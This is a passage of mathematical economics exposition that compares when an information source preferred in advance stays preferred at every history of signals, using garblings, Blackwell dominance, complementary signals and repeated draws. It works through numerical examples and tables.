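Their Theorem 5 turns the definition into a condition on the sources. The source f is sequentially most valuable if and only if, for every on-path xᵗ, f[xᵗ] is δ-sufficient for g[xᵗ] in the surviving states under the adjusted weights. Here δ-sufficiency is the mixture condition that ranks sources in advance when the same problem repeats.

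The theorem follows from the ex-ante result. After the history xᵗ, the decision maker faces a discounted problem with fewer periods, in which f[xᵗ] and g[xᵗ] are the two sources and only the surviving states are possible. Adjusting the weights multiplies all remaining payoffs by the same positive number, which doesn't affect the ranking. So the ex-ante result gives the condition at xᵗ, and the definition requires that condition at each history separately. The garblings for different histories may be unrelated.

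The weights matter in this condition. Just before the theorem, Renou and Venel describe the condition more loosely, as requiring g[xᵗ] to be a garbled version of f[xᵗ]. If that meant a garbling of the whole remaining series of signals, the theorem would be false. Suppose f will reveal the state in the last period and g will reveal it in the next one. Each whole series is a garbling of the other, but anyone with a decision to make before the last period prefers g.

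The latest revision on record dates from April 2025. In May 2026, Whitmeyer and Williams still cited the work as an unpublished manuscript and described the ranking as a preference at every history.

If the number of signals is finite, anyone who knows the joint process can check the condition in finitely many steps. If f sends one of two signals in each of three periods, there are at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 histories to check. When only one period is left, its adjusted weight is 1, so the condition becomes ordinary Blackwell dominance between the two final signals, given the signals f has already sent.

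### A source that passes at every history

Suppose source f delivers nothing in periods 1 and 2 and reveals the state in period 3. Source g delivers one signal of accuracy 3/5 in period 2 and nothing in the other periods. The two states are equally likely, and the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

| When she compares the sources | Adjusted weights | What f will deliver | What g will deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
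| At the start | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | The state, in period 3 | The signal, in period 2 |
| After period 1 | 2/3, 1/3 | The state, in period 3 | The signal, in period 2 |
| After period 2 | 1 | The state, in period 3 | Nothing |

After period 1, g's signal will be available for all of the remaining weight, but the owner of f will know the state for only 1/3 of it. To imitate g, she tosses a coin in period 2. In period 3 she reports the true state with probability 4/5 and the other state with probability 1/5. The weighted probability of a correct report is (2/3)(1/2) + (1/3)(4/5) = 3/5, which matches g, so f passes.

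At the start, half the weight is on period 1, when neither source has delivered anything. The same imitation works for the other half, so f passes at the start too. After period 2, the comparison is easy because g's signal has already arrived.

The joint process makes no difference in this example. She learns nothing from f before period 3, so her history contains nothing that could be related to g's signal.

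### Arriving late

The last row of the table reflects the assumption that someone who changes from f to g remembers everything f has sent, but has not seen g's earlier signals and cannot look them up.

This can make a source much less useful to a latecomer than to someone who followed it from the start. Suppose g reports a fair coin toss in period 1. In period 2 it reports a second toss, which matches the first if the state is H and differs from it if the state is L. Anyone who sees both reports knows the state, but the second report alone is heads half the time in either state. Let f send a single signal of accuracy 3/4 in period 1, independent of the coins. After that signal, she can learn nothing more from either source, so she has no reason to leave f. At the start, however, f doesn't beat g if period 2 has any weight, because only g can make her certain of the state. A source can therefore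 pass the comparison after every signal it sends and still fail the on-path ranking, which also includes the comparison at the start.

Now suppose g repeats its first report along with the second, as a research service with an archive would. Someone who has followed g from the start learns nothing extra, so every ex-ante comparison stays the same. But someone who switches from f to g after period 1 now learns the state. Two versions of g that are equivalent in advance can therefore lead to different on-path comparisons. If a source has an archive, g's signals have to include it, or the comparison will understate the value of switching to g.

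### Other ways to define the ranking

Renou and Venel regard their definition as a natural starting point. They mention several alternatives but don't prove a theorem for any of them. These include a ranking over all joint processes, a comparison at off-path histories and a free choice of source in every period.

#### All joint processes

Someone who doesn't know how the sources are related might want f to pass for *every* joint process that fits them. That would be very demanding, since even a source that is worthless by itself can help someone who already has another signal.

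Suppose f sends a signal of accuracy 3/4 in period 1 and nothing afterwards. Source g reports a coin toss in period 2. The coin lands heads with probability 1/2 in either state, so on its own it carries no information about the state. In one joint process consistent with these sources, the coin lands heads with probability 2/3 when f's signal is right and never when it is wrong. The overall probability of heads is still (3/4)(2/3) = 1/2. But anyone who has seen f's signal learns from heads that the signal was right, and so learns the state. In the bet from the beginning of this section, changing to the coin after a high signal is then worth 1/2. If the coin is instead independent of f, changing to it is worth nothing. So f fails under the first joint process and passes under the second.

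Renou and Venel also contrast their definition with work by the economists Benjamin Brooks, Alexander Frankel and Emir Kamenica, who ask whether a person who has already seen some signal z would rather see x or y next. They require the same answer whatever z is and however it is correlated with x and y. In Renou and Venel's two-period version, both sources deliver z in period 1, f delivers x and g delivers y in period 2, and only period 2 has any weight. Renou and Venel's definition requires x to be better after every value of z, but only for one given joint process.

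Suppose x has accuracy 3/4 and y has accuracy 2/3, with independent errors, and the decision maker first sees a third signal, z. If z's errors are independent of both, x is better after every value of z. If z is a copy of x, y is better, because x would tell her nothing new. So x is preferred at every history under the first joint process, but it does not meet the stricter requirement.

Whitmeyer and Williams extend the stricter requirement to several periods with a condition called reveal-or-refine. They also compare sources after each history of f, whatever other information the person has, but they treat latecomers differently. They compare the value of having followed f from the start with the value of having followed g from the start, given that a particular history of f has occurred. In their comparison, a person using g has therefore seen all of g's earlier signals.

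#### Off-path histories

The on-path ranking covers only histories that f can produce, so it excludes those in which someone has already spent time with g. Suppose f sends a signal of accuracy 3/4 in period 1 and nothing in period 2, while g sends nothing in period 1 and a noisy copy of f's signal, with accuracy 2/3, in period 2. At the start f is better, and after f's signal the noisy copy is useless, so the ranking places f above g. But someone who has spent period 1 with g has seen no signal. In period 2 she can get a signal of accuracy 2/3 by staying with g and nothing by moving to f, so she stays, and f would not rank above g if the ranking included this history.

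A comparison at off-path histories would matter to someone who has inherited a subscription or chosen the wrong source by mistake. It would need further assumptions, such as what she believes after a sequence of signals that has probability zero in every state.

#### A free choice every period

In Definition 3, the alternative to staying with f is to use g for the rest of the time. She cannot borrow g for one period and then come back. The three-period example shows how much this can matter. In the matching problem, which pays 1 for naming the true state, the weighted payoffs are:

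| Sources used | Payoff |
|---|---|
| g in all periods | 0.550 |
| f in all periods | 0.583 |
| f in period 1, g in period 2, f in period 3 | 0.617 |

Source f is sequentially most valuable here because she would not want to switch permanently to g at any point. But if she could choose a source in each period, she would take g's signal in period 2 and return to f in time to learn the state. "Most valuable" therefore refers to a comparison between using f to the end and using g to the end, not to the best choice in each period.

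## Why can a source that wins in advance lose along the way?

With two periods, the ex-ante and on-path rankings make different comparisons for period 2. Let v(…) be the highest expected payoff in period 2 for someone who has seen the signals in the brackets.

| When she compares | Using f | Using g |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | v(x₁, x₂) | v(y₁, y₂) |
| After a particular x₁ | v(x₁, x₂) for that x₁ | v(x₁, y₂) for that x₁ |

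The first row averages over every x₁ that f may send, while the second fixes one x₁ at a time. The second row also has x₁ on both sides, because she keeps f's first signal whichever source she uses next.

A source can therefore win at the start and lose later because it has already given its best signal, because its later signals are good after some first signals and poor after others, or because its first signal makes the other source more useful. In the examples below, the states H and L are equally likely and signals have independent errors unless stated otherwise. In each example, f beats g in every sequential problem, which is the most demanding ex-ante test.

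### Early delivery

Suppose f delivers a signal of accuracy 0.9 in period 1 and nothing in period 2. Source g delivers a signal of accuracy 0.7 in period 1 and another of accuracy 0.6 in period 2. Even if both of g's signals point to H, they raise the probability of H only to 7/9, which is less than the 0.9 that f's one signal can achieve. The owner of f can therefore simulate both of g's signals as soon as her own arrives, using these probabilities:

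| Fictitious signals | After a high signal from f | After a low signal from f |
|---|---|---|
| High, high | 0.4575 | 0.0825 |
| High, low | 0.2925 | 0.1675 |
| Low, high | 0.1675 | 0.2925 |
| Low, low | 0.0825 | 0.4575 |

In state H, for instance, she draws two high signals with probability 0.9 × 0.4575 + 0.1 × 0.0825 = 0.42, the same probability with which g sends two high signals (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42). She acts on the first fictitious signal in period 1 and saves the second for period 2. This procedure is an adapted garbling, so f is at least as good as g in every sequential problem.

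Once f's signal has arrived, only g has anything left to deliver. Consider a bet in period 2 that pays 1 in state H and loses 10 in state L. It is worth taking only if the probability of H is above 10/11, or about 0.91. A high signal from f leaves her at 0.9, so if she stays with f she declines the bet and gets 0. If she switches, g's second signal is high with probability 0.58 and raises her belief to about 0.93. She then takes the bet, and switching is worth

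(0.9)(0.6)(1) − (0.1)(0.4)(10) = 0.14.

After a low signal from f, the opposite bet gives her the same reason to switch. So she no longer prefers f after either signal, although she did at the start.

f's initial advantage came from its first signal, and she keeps that signal if she switches. She is now choosing between no further information and a signal of accuracy 0.6. Switching could still help if the first signal were more accurate, unless it were perfect. Suppose its accuracy were 0.99. After a high first signal, she would decline a bet that pays 1 or loses 120, but a high signal from g would make the bet worth taking, so switching would be worth about 0.11. Likewise, a patient with a very reassuring scan may want a weaker second test before agreeing to a dangerous operation.

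### Uneven delivery

Now let f's first signal be a fair coin toss unrelated to the state. f reveals the state in period 2 if the coin lands heads, and gives no further signal otherwise. Source g gives one signal, of accuracy 0.6, in period 2. The coin could represent whether a laboratory will have a scarce machine free. The patient gets a conclusive test if the machine is free and no test otherwise.

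The owner of f can imitate g by guessing after tails and reporting the true state with probability 0.7 after heads. Her report is then right with probability (1/2)(1/2) + (1/2)(0.7) = 0.6. Since g sends nothing in period 1, she never has to simulate a signal before she has the information to do so, and f again wins in every sequential problem.

After tails, however, f has nothing left and g still has its signal. In the matching problem, which pays 1 for naming the true state, the expected payoffs in period 2 are:

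| First signal from f | Staying with f | Switching to g |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Tails | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the average, the advantage of 0.4 after heads outweighs the disadvantage of 0.1 after tails. Renou and Venel's on-path ranking doesn't let an advantage after one outcome offset a disadvantage after another.

A source that wins in advance can still lose later with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Suppose f reveals the state with probability h instead of 1/2. Someone who reports the state when she knows it and guesses otherwise is right with probability (1 + h)/2, which is at least g's accuracy of 0.6 if h is at least 0.2. So f wins in advance even if it tells her nothing four times out of five. If g's accuracy is only 0.505, then h = 0.01 is enough, and 99 times out of 100 she will wish she could switch to g.

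### Complementary signals

In the last example, f's first signal is again a fair coin toss unrelated to the state, and its second signal has accuracy 0.6. Source g sends a single signal in period 2, which reports whether the coin matches the state (heads matches H and tails matches L). The signals of the two sources are not independent given the state.

Someone who has only g learns nothing about the state, because the coin matches it half the time in both H and L. The owner of f can imitate g by tossing a coin of her own, so f wins in every sequential problem. But anyone who has seen the coin can work out the state from g's report, since heads and a match together mean H. At that point f offers only its remaining signal, which has accuracy 0.6, so it loses to g after both heads and tails.

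The example doesn't depend on g being perfect. If g's report is right with probability r, it is a signal of accuracy r for someone who knows the coin. Source f passes when r is between 0.5 and 0.6 and fails when r is above 0.6.

This structure is called XOR in computer science. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) measures the value of signals by how well they let someone estimate an unknown quantity. By that measure, two signals of this kind are worth 0 separately and 1/4 together.

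#### Complements and substitutes

Economists call such signals complements. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, proposed a definition that covers all decision problems at once. Two signals s₁ and s₂ are complements if, in every problem, each becomes more valuable when the other is available. They are substitutes if each becomes less valuable. Counting ties as acceptable, the condition for complements is

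v(s₁, s₂) − v(s₁) ≥ v(s₂) − v(nothing),

or, after moving terms,

v(s₁, s₂) + v(nothing) ≥ v(s₁) + v(s₂).

Half the left side is the value of a lottery that delivers both signals or neither, with equal chances, and half the right side is the value of a lottery that is equally likely to deliver either signal alone. The signals are therefore complements when the first lottery Blackwell-dominates the second. Börgers and colleagues characterise complementarity through a Blackwell comparison of this kind. The coin and g's report meet the condition in every problem because neither has any value on its own.

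Many pairs are neither complements nor substitutes by this definition, including the signals of accuracy 0.9 and 0.6 from the early-delivery example. In the matching problem, the weaker signal can't overturn the stronger, so the left side is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, the right side is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, and the signals act as substitutes. In the bet that pays 1 or loses 10, neither signal is worth anything alone, but the two together are worth (1/2)(0.14) = 0.07, so they act as complements.

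Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, criticise the earlier definition for this reason. Their example is a commuter who can check the temperature and the dew point. Rain is likely when the two are close, so the readings are complements when she is deciding whether to take an umbrella. They are substitutes when she is deciding how warmly to dress, because either reading tells her much of what she needs. Chen and Waggoner therefore define both terms relative to a particular decision problem. They also ask whether any signals, apart from trivial cases, are substitutes in every problem, and their answer is mostly no.

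The on-path ranking covers every problem, so f can fail it even though g's signal is a substitute in some of them. Someone who faces only the matching problem has no reason to leave f after its signal of accuracy 0.9, but someone who faces the bet does, so f fails the ranking.

The first signal moves her belief to 0.9 or 0.1, and she declines the bet at both, so on its own it never changes what she does. Yet it raises the average value of g's second signal from 0 to 0.07. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove more generally in *All Substitution Is Local* that when signals have independent errors, a signal that never changes the decision can't lower the value of another signal and may raise it.

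The proof uses the convexity of payoffs in beliefs. Let V(p) be the best expected payoff from acting now at belief p, and W(p) the best expected payoff from seeing g's signal before acting, so that g's signal is worth W(p) − V(p). If the same action is best at every belief that f's signal can produce, V is linear over those beliefs, and its average after f's signal equals its value at the starting belief. W is convex, so its average is at least its starting value. The value of g's signal therefore stays the same or rises, on average, after f's signal.

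So one signal can reduce the value of another only if the first sometimes changes the decision. In a three-state example, Shah and colleagues start from a belief at which two actions are equally good and consider two signals that each help choose between them. Seeing one lowers the value of the other from 5/2 to 3/32.

The two rankings can disagree without complementarity. In the uneven-delivery example, the coin doesn't change the value of g's signal, yet f still loses after tails. Complementarity also doesn't guarantee disagreement. If f's second signal revealed the state, f would be at least as good as g at every history, however much seeing the coin increased the value of g's report.

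Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, uses the word differently, for sources that are not combined. The decision maker learns what problem she faces and then consults one source. Suppose there are three states, one source reveals whether the first is true, and another reveals whether the third is. A benchmark source provides the signal from one of these two, chosen at random, along with which one it came from. Neither source beats the benchmark in every problem, but being able to choose between them is always at least as good, because she can consult the one that suits the problem. She never sees both signals, so their correlation doesn't matter.

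### Changing the joint process

Shah and colleagues use a measure that calculates the value of the second signal from its own probabilities in each state. They point out that this captures the real interaction only when the two signals are independent given the state. For the coin and g's report, the measure gives zero interaction at every belief, although the two together reveal everything.

In all three examples, a different joint process can keep f from losing in the on-path ranking. The probabilities of each source on its own stay the same, so the ex-ante ranking doesn't change.

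| Example | Joint process under which f fails | Joint process under which f passes |
|---|---|---|
| Early delivery | Errors are independent | g's signals are noisy copies of f's, drawn with the probabilities in the first example |
| Uneven delivery | g has accuracy 0.6 after heads and after tails | g has accuracy 0.7 after heads and 0.5 after tails |
| Complementary signals | g reports whether f's coin matches the state | g reports an unrelated coin toss |

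In the middle row, g is right 60 per cent of the time under both processes. Under the second process, g's useful signals all come after heads, when f will reveal the state anyway. After tails, g is as uninformative as f.

*Comparisons of Signals* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2024) describes a signal by its correlation with other signals as well as with the state. Under its stricter ranking, the better signal must remain better whatever else a person knows. This requires each realisation of the better signal either to reveal the state or to determine what the other signal would have been. When errors are independent, the signal of accuracy 0.9 does neither, so g can still add information. Whitmeyer and Williams require the same condition in every period and note that a source can be preferred in advance without meeting it.

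### Has she changed her mind?

If she preferred f to g at the start, and her tastes and prior have not changed, how can she prefer g to f one period later?

The menu has changed, while her preferences have stayed the same. At the start, "g" means using g in both periods. After f's first signal it means having used f in period 1 and using g in period 2. The expected payoffs in period 2, calculated at the start, are:

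| Example | Decision in period 2 | g from the start | f to the end | f, then g if it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early delivery | Bet paying 1 or −10 on H | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Uneven delivery | Matching problem | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Complementary signals | Matching problem | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Her initial evaluation of the last plan already includes everything she later hopes to gain by switching. In the uneven-delivery example, switching after tails gains 0.1. Tails has probability 1/2, so the plan that includes the switch is worth 0.05 more at the start.

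Wanting to switch doesn't mean she was wrong to choose f. With only f and g on offer, f was the better choice in the matching problem, and tails was bad luck. In the complementary example she wasn't even unlucky. If she had started with g, its report would have told her nothing, because she would never have seen the coin.

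## When do the two rankings agree?

A source that is preferred at every history is also preferred in advance, because the on-path ranking includes the comparison at the start. The converse needs a further condition to rule out histories where g has more to offer than f, as it did when f had already delivered its best signal.

Renou and Venel's theorem gives an exact test for the on-path ranking, but using it means checking each history separately. The conditions below make that unnecessary. Most of them relate the two sources' signals to each other, and the last one makes every period look alike. Results with no named author are short deductions from the definitions.

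### Nested signals

The sources are *nested* if, at every date, f's signals so far determine g's signals so far. For example, a premium subscription might include everything in the basic one on the same day it appears there.

With nested sources, f is at least as good as g after every history. Someone who switches to g after seeing xᵗ will base her action at a later date s on xᵗ and g's signals from period t + 1 to s. If she stays with f, she can work out those signals from xˢ and take the same action, so her payoff is the same whatever happens. She may do better by using the rest of f's signals. The argument holds for any discount weights and for payoffs that link the periods.

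The timing of the information matters because if f sends in period 3 what g sends in period 2, someone who cares mainly about period 2 would still switch to g after period 1.

For a single period, two experiments can always be nested if one Blackwell-dominates the other. *Information Hierarchies*, by Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, shows that some pair of signals has the same probabilities as the two experiments and lets the better-informed person see everything the other sees. One way to build such a pair is to garble the better signal to produce the worse one, then show the better-informed person both. The garbled signal adds nothing about the state beyond what the better signal reveals, so the better experiment is worth the same as before.

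This doesn't extend to larger collections. Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica find collections of experiments for which no choice of signals nests every pair ranked by Blackwell's order at once. Someone who compares two newspapers can hope that one contains the other, but this may be impossible for all the ranked pairs on a newsstand together.

### Knowing the signal or knowing the state

Nesting is a stronger condition than necessary, because someone who knows the state has no use for g's signals. The *reveal-or-refine* condition of Brooks and colleagues, which Whitmeyer and Williams apply at every date, requires only that f's signals so far either reveal the state or determine g's.

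The alarm from the earlier example sounds with probability 2/5 in state 1 and never in state 0. Here, f checks the alarm every period and passes on g's signal for that period whenever the alarm is silent. If the alarm sounds, f's observer misses g's signal, so the sources are not nested. But she then knows the state is 1 and doesn't need the signal. Until then, she has seen everything g has sent.

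Someone who stays with f can therefore copy any plan for using g until she learns the state, and then choose the best actions for that state. No plan for using g can do better. This holds from any history onward, so f ranks at least as high as g in the on-path ranking as well as the ex-ante one.

Whitmeyer and Williams prove the stronger result that reveal-or-refine holds at every date if and only if f is at least as good as g in every sequential problem, whatever other sources the decision maker has. The copying argument shows that the condition is sufficient, because f's user can still do anything g's user can when both have the same other sources. To show that it is necessary, suppose the condition fails at some date, and consider a problem in which only the action at that date affects the payoff. By the one-period theorem of Brooks and colleagues, there are payoffs and an additional signal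 that make g better than f.

The problem in that proof has no link between periods, so the same condition is necessary even if we consider only separable problems. The rankings for separable and sequential problems coincide when they have to hold whatever else she knows. They can differ when she has no other sources, as the example of the worse signal showed.

The same requirement also rules out the reversal. Suppose one source delivers signal α first and another delivers signal β first, and both signals are available by period 2 either way. Whitmeyer and Williams show that the α-first source is better, whatever else the decision-maker knows, exactly when α alone is better than β alone in this strict sense. The example's signals, with accuracies 3/4 and 2/3, don't meet the requirement because their errors are independent.

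Whitmeyer and Williams also prove that the timing of the comparison doesn't matter under this strict ranking. Source f is better at the start, whatever else she knows, if and only if it is better at every history, whatever else she knows. They show that being better at every history implies being better at the start by averaging over the possible first-period signals. They prove the converse using reveal-or-refine and the copying argument.

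They assume that g's user has followed it from the start, but the conclusion also holds for the late switch that Renou and Venel consider. A late switcher knows xᵗ and whatever g sends afterwards. Someone who stays with f either knows the state or knows all of that too.

Reveal-or-refine is sufficient for agreement but not necessary. In the earlier example where f revealed the state only in period 3, f was preferred at every history, even though someone observing f knew neither the state nor g's signal in period 2. The strict condition fails there because it also covers people who care only about period 2.

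### Noisy copies

The signals of g can also be noisy copies of f's instead of being determined by them. In *The Value and Cost of Information*, Tamuz (2026) writes a garbling as a function of a signal and noise that is independent of the state. For comparisons at a history, the noise must be independent of the state and f's signals jointly.

For example, whether a signal of accuracy 3/4 is right is independent of the state, but anyone who has seen the signal can work out the state by learning whether it is right.

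Suppose g's signal in each period depends only on f's signals up to that period and on noise that is independent of the state and of all f's signals. Generating g by applying an adapted garbling to f produces this joint process. Under this process, f is at least as good as g after every history.

The proof repeats the simulation argument, starting after xᵗ. From then on, g's signals depend on xᵗ, f's later signals and the noise, including noise that went into g's earlier signals. If she stays with f, she can generate her own noise with the same probabilities and combine it with f's signals as they arrive to produce fictitious signals from g. In each surviving state, these have the same probabilities as the signals she would have received by switching, so she can take the same actions with the same probabilities.

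She doesn't need to know g's actual past signals. Suppose f sends one signal in period 1. Source g sends a copy of it in period 1, reversed if a fair coin lands heads, and announces how the coin landed in period 2. The announcement is valuable to someone who has followed g from the start, because she can then recover the original signal. It is no use to someone who switches from f, because she already has that signal.

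If f ranks above g in Greenshtein's order, meaning that f beats g in every sequential problem, his theorem supplies an adapted garbling that defines a joint process under which f is preferred at every history. The two rankings therefore agree for *some* joint process, but not necessarily for all of them. In the early-delivery example, f remained preferred when g's signals were noisy copies of f's, but not when the errors were independent.

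Greenshtein proved a related lemma that conditions on the other source, g. For two periods, in the joint process that an adapted garbling produces, f's signals x₁ and x₂ together are at least as informative as g's second signal, y₂, given g's first signal, y₁. His proof uses the fact that the probabilities of y₂ do not depend on the state once x₁, x₂ and y₁ are known.

The on-path ranking instead fixes f's first signal and compares f's second signal with g's second signal. Both results come from the same property of the noise, but the lemma doesn't show whether she would switch, because it compares y₂ with all of f's signals, including the one she has already seen.

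A third source can also remove the noise from a noisy copy. A fair coin toss is a garbling of every source, but it reveals the state to anyone who has a third source reporting whether the coin matches the state. A noisy copy of f is therefore guaranteed to be no more useful than f only for someone whose other information reveals nothing about the noise. Reveal-or-refine guarantees that f is at least as useful as the other source, whatever other information someone has.

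### Preferred at every history without an adapted garbling

The on-path ranking is not enough to detect an adapted garbling. Even if f is preferred to g at every history under some joint process, f does not necessarily beat g in every sequential problem, as the example of the worse signal first shows.

Let test A have accuracy 3/4 and test B have accuracy 2/3, with independent errors. A laboratory runs each test once. Source f reports A's result in period 1 and B's in period 2. Source g reports the same two results in the opposite order.

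At the start, f dominates g in every period, so f is preferred in every discounted problem. After A's result arrives, f will still provide B's result, while g will only repeat A's. So f is also preferred at every history, for any discount weights. Even if g's second report included an archive, the only new information in it would be B's result, and the two sources would tie.

Yet no adapted garbling exists, as the example with a fee for waiting showed. Renou and Venel's on-path ranking covers only discounted problems, which have no such fee linking the periods. So passing at every history doesn't make f the better source for someone who must decide when to act.

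The result also depends on both sources reporting the same run of each test. Suppose instead that g runs the tests again on a new sample. With equally likely states and the earlier bet that pays 1 in state H and loses 4 in state L, a new run of A is again worth 5/16 after a favourable first result. B's result from f is worth (3/4)(2/3)(1) − (1/4)(1/3)(4) = 1/6, so she switches to g. The ex-ante ranking in discounted problems is the same for both laboratories.

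### A new draw every period

Many sources repeat the same experiment, as when a factory tests one item a day or a pollster questions one voter at a time. Suppose f delivers a new draw of one experiment each period, g delivers a new draw of another, and draws from different periods are independent given the state. f's and g's draws within a period may be related in any way, because someone who switches from f to g sees only g's later draws.

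After any history, f and g then each offer more draws of the same kind as before. Past signals have changed the decision maker's beliefs, but this doesn't affect the ranking, which has to hold for every prior. Only the number of remaining periods and their weights can change the comparison.

With an infinite horizon and a constant discount factor, infinitely many draws remain after every history, and the adjusted weights equal the original ones. The comparison after every history is therefore the same as the one at the start, so the two rankings agree. If a signal has ruled out some states, f still passes, because a garbling that works in all states also works in those that remain.

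This argument depends on the constant discount factor. If the weights fall faster and faster, the next period eventually carries almost all the remaining weight. The comparison is then nearly the same as comparing one draw of f with one draw of g, so f may rank below g even though there is no last period.

#### The last draw

Now suppose there is a last period and it has positive weight. When it arrives, each source has one draw left. If every signal is possible in every state, no state has been ruled out by then, so one draw of f must Blackwell-dominate one draw of g.

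That requirement is also sufficient. If one draw of f dominates one draw of g, then n draws of f dominate n draws of g for every n, by Blackwell's 1951 result on repeated observations. So f dominates g in every remaining period. If the last period has positive weight, the on-path ranking is the same as Blackwell's order for a single draw, whatever the horizon or the other weights.

The ex-ante ranking can be weaker than the ranking at every history. Someone who makes a single decision, in period T, will have seen T draws by then. For her to prefer f in advance, T draws of f need only dominate T draws of g. Blackwell asked whether this could happen when one draw of f does not dominate one draw of g, and several authors later found examples.

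Two draws of a source f can dominate two draws of a source g even though three draws of f don't dominate three of g. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) discusses an example. Each draw of f is right with probability 0.4, wrong with probability 0.1 and blank with probability 0.5. Each draw of g names a state and is right with probability 0.695.

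One draw from f doesn't dominate one draw from g either. In the matching problem, one draw from f earns 0.4 + 0.5/2 = 0.65, with a guess whenever the draw is blank, while one draw from g earns 0.695.

For larger samples, it helps that dominance adds up. If m draws of f dominate m draws of g, and n dominate n, then m + n dominate m + n, because she can apply the two garblings to separate batches. Five draws of f also dominate five of g. To check this, start from equal odds and consider a bet that pays 1 in state H and loses c in state L:

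| Loss c in state L | Value of the bet after five draws of f | Value of the bet after five draws of g |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| 4 | 0.217 | 0.194 |
| 16 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| 64 | 0.029 | 0 |

Checking these losses is enough because, between consecutive losses, the value under f falls linearly in c, while the value under g is convex and so never exceeds the line joining its endpoints. Above 64, the bet is worthless under g. The experiments treat the two states symmetrically, so bets on L give the same result. With two states, these bets are enough to establish dominance in every problem.

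Every whole number from 4 upwards is a sum of twos and fives. So n draws of f dominate n draws of g when n = 2 and when n ≥ 4, but not when n = 1 or n = 3.

#### As the deadline approaches

Suppose she has ten periods and makes a single decision at the end. She prefers f whatever the decision is, both at the start and when four draws remain. This ranking fails when three draws remain, holds when two remain, and fails again when one remains.

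If she instead decides in every period and discounts by a factor of 0.9, the adjusted weights combine samples of different sizes. The table shows both cases. The middle columns give the probability that she names the state correctly if she starts from equal odds and uses all the remaining draws.

| Draws left | Correct with f | Correct with g | f preferred, one decision at the end | f preferred, a decision every period |
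|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.695 | No | No |
| 2 | 0.725 | 0.695 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0.775 | 0.778 | No | No |
| 4 | 0.811 | 0.778 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.840 | 0.830 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.863 | 0.830 | Yes | Yes |

The alternation in the fourth column comes from ties. As with the earlier signal of accuracy 3/4, only odd-numbered draws of g improve her answer in the matching problem. Every draw of f helps, because its draws are often blank and a new one can break a tie.

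The last column doesn't alternate, since someone who decides every period averages over the good and bad sample sizes. She prefers f as long as at least four periods remain. With an infinite horizon this is always true, so she always prefers f, even though a single draw of f doesn't dominate a single draw of g.

A very long horizon is therefore different from an infinite one. With a hundred periods and the same discount factor, f is preferred in advance but fails the on-path ranking. It fails only in the last three periods, which carry about one hundred-thousandth of the total weight, so the failure hardly matters to someone choosing a source in advance. It matters more once those three periods are all that remain.

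#### Large fixed samples

Azrieli (2014), in *Comment on "The Law of Large Demand for Information"*, used the term eventual Blackwell sufficiency for the case where n draws of one experiment dominate n draws of another for every large enough n. He showed that this order ranks strictly more pairs than Blackwell's. It ranks strictly fewer than an older order by the economists Giuseppe Moscarini and Lones Smith, who let the required number of draws depend on the decision problem. He left open how to recognise eventual sufficiency from a single draw.

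Mu and colleagues answered the question for two states with *Rényi divergences*, a family of measures of how different a signal's probabilities are in the two states. For states θ and θ′ and a number t > 0 other than 1, the divergence of experiment f is

Rₜ = (1/(t − 1)) × log Σ f(x | θ)ᵗ f(x | θ′)¹⁻ᵗ,

with the sum running over the signals x. The value at t = 1 is the limit of this expression.

When draws are independent, the sum becomes a product, so n draws have exactly n times the divergence of one. Comparing divergences therefore gives the same result for every sample size. Also, for each t there is a decision problem in which a higher divergence means a higher expected payoff. So if n draws of f strictly dominate n draws of g for even one n, f must have the higher divergence at every t and in both states.

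Mu and colleagues prove that this necessary condition is also sufficient, apart from borderline cases. They assume that no signal can shift the odds without limit and that the two experiments differ in the most extreme beliefs they can produce. Under these assumptions, f dominates g in all large enough samples exactly when all of f's divergences are higher than g's.

For the family that contains the pair above, the condition reduces to a single inequality. Let g be wrong with probability α, and let f be blank half the time and wrong with probability β. Then f dominates in large samples if

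√(α(1 − α)) > √(β(1/2 − β)) + 1/4.

Azrieli conjectured this and proved it for β = 0, and Mu and colleagues proved the remaining cases. With α = 0.305 and β = 0.1, the left side is about 0.460 and the right side is 0.450.

Doubling those numbers gives the rate at which mistakes disappear. Tamuz explains that if there are finitely many actions and a single best one in each state, the chance of choosing a wrong action falls exponentially with the number of draws, at a rate that depends on the experiment but not on the decision or the prior. Here each extra draw eventually multiplies that chance by about 0.90 under f and 0.92 under g. These two factors are close, which is why f's advantage is still fragile at three draws.

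Mu and colleagues show that for any experiment f with limited signals that can lead to at least three different posteriors, some two-signal experiment g is unranked against f for one draw but worse than f in all large samples. So almost any source that repeats an experiment has a rival that anyone with a single, distant decision would rank lower in advance, but may still prefer for the last draw.

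## What does the right to change sources add?

Suppose the decision maker starts with f but may switch permanently to g, either before the first signal or after any later one. Switching is free, and from then on she sees only g's new signals. The right to switch can't lower her best expected payoff, because she can ignore it. To find out how much it adds, she can work backwards from the last period. Let G(xᵗ) be the most she can expect from the remaining periods if she switches right after the history xᵗ, and let S(xᵗ) be the most she can expect if she has not yet used the right. Then

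S(xᵗ) = max{ G(xᵗ), E[ δₜ₊₁V(pₜ₊₁) + S(xᵗ⁺¹) | xᵗ ] },

where pₜ₊₁ is her belief after f's next signal, and S is zero after the last period. The second term in the maximum is her payoff from staying with f for at least one more period. The right is worth S at the start minus the payoff from using f throughout.

### When nobody would pay for the right

For given discount weights and a given joint process, the right to change sources adds no value in any discounted problem if and only if f passes the on-path ranking.

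If f passes, the right to change sources adds nothing. At any history where a plan leaves f, she has a way of staying with f that earns at least as much in every surviving state, so staying instead doesn't lower her total payoff.

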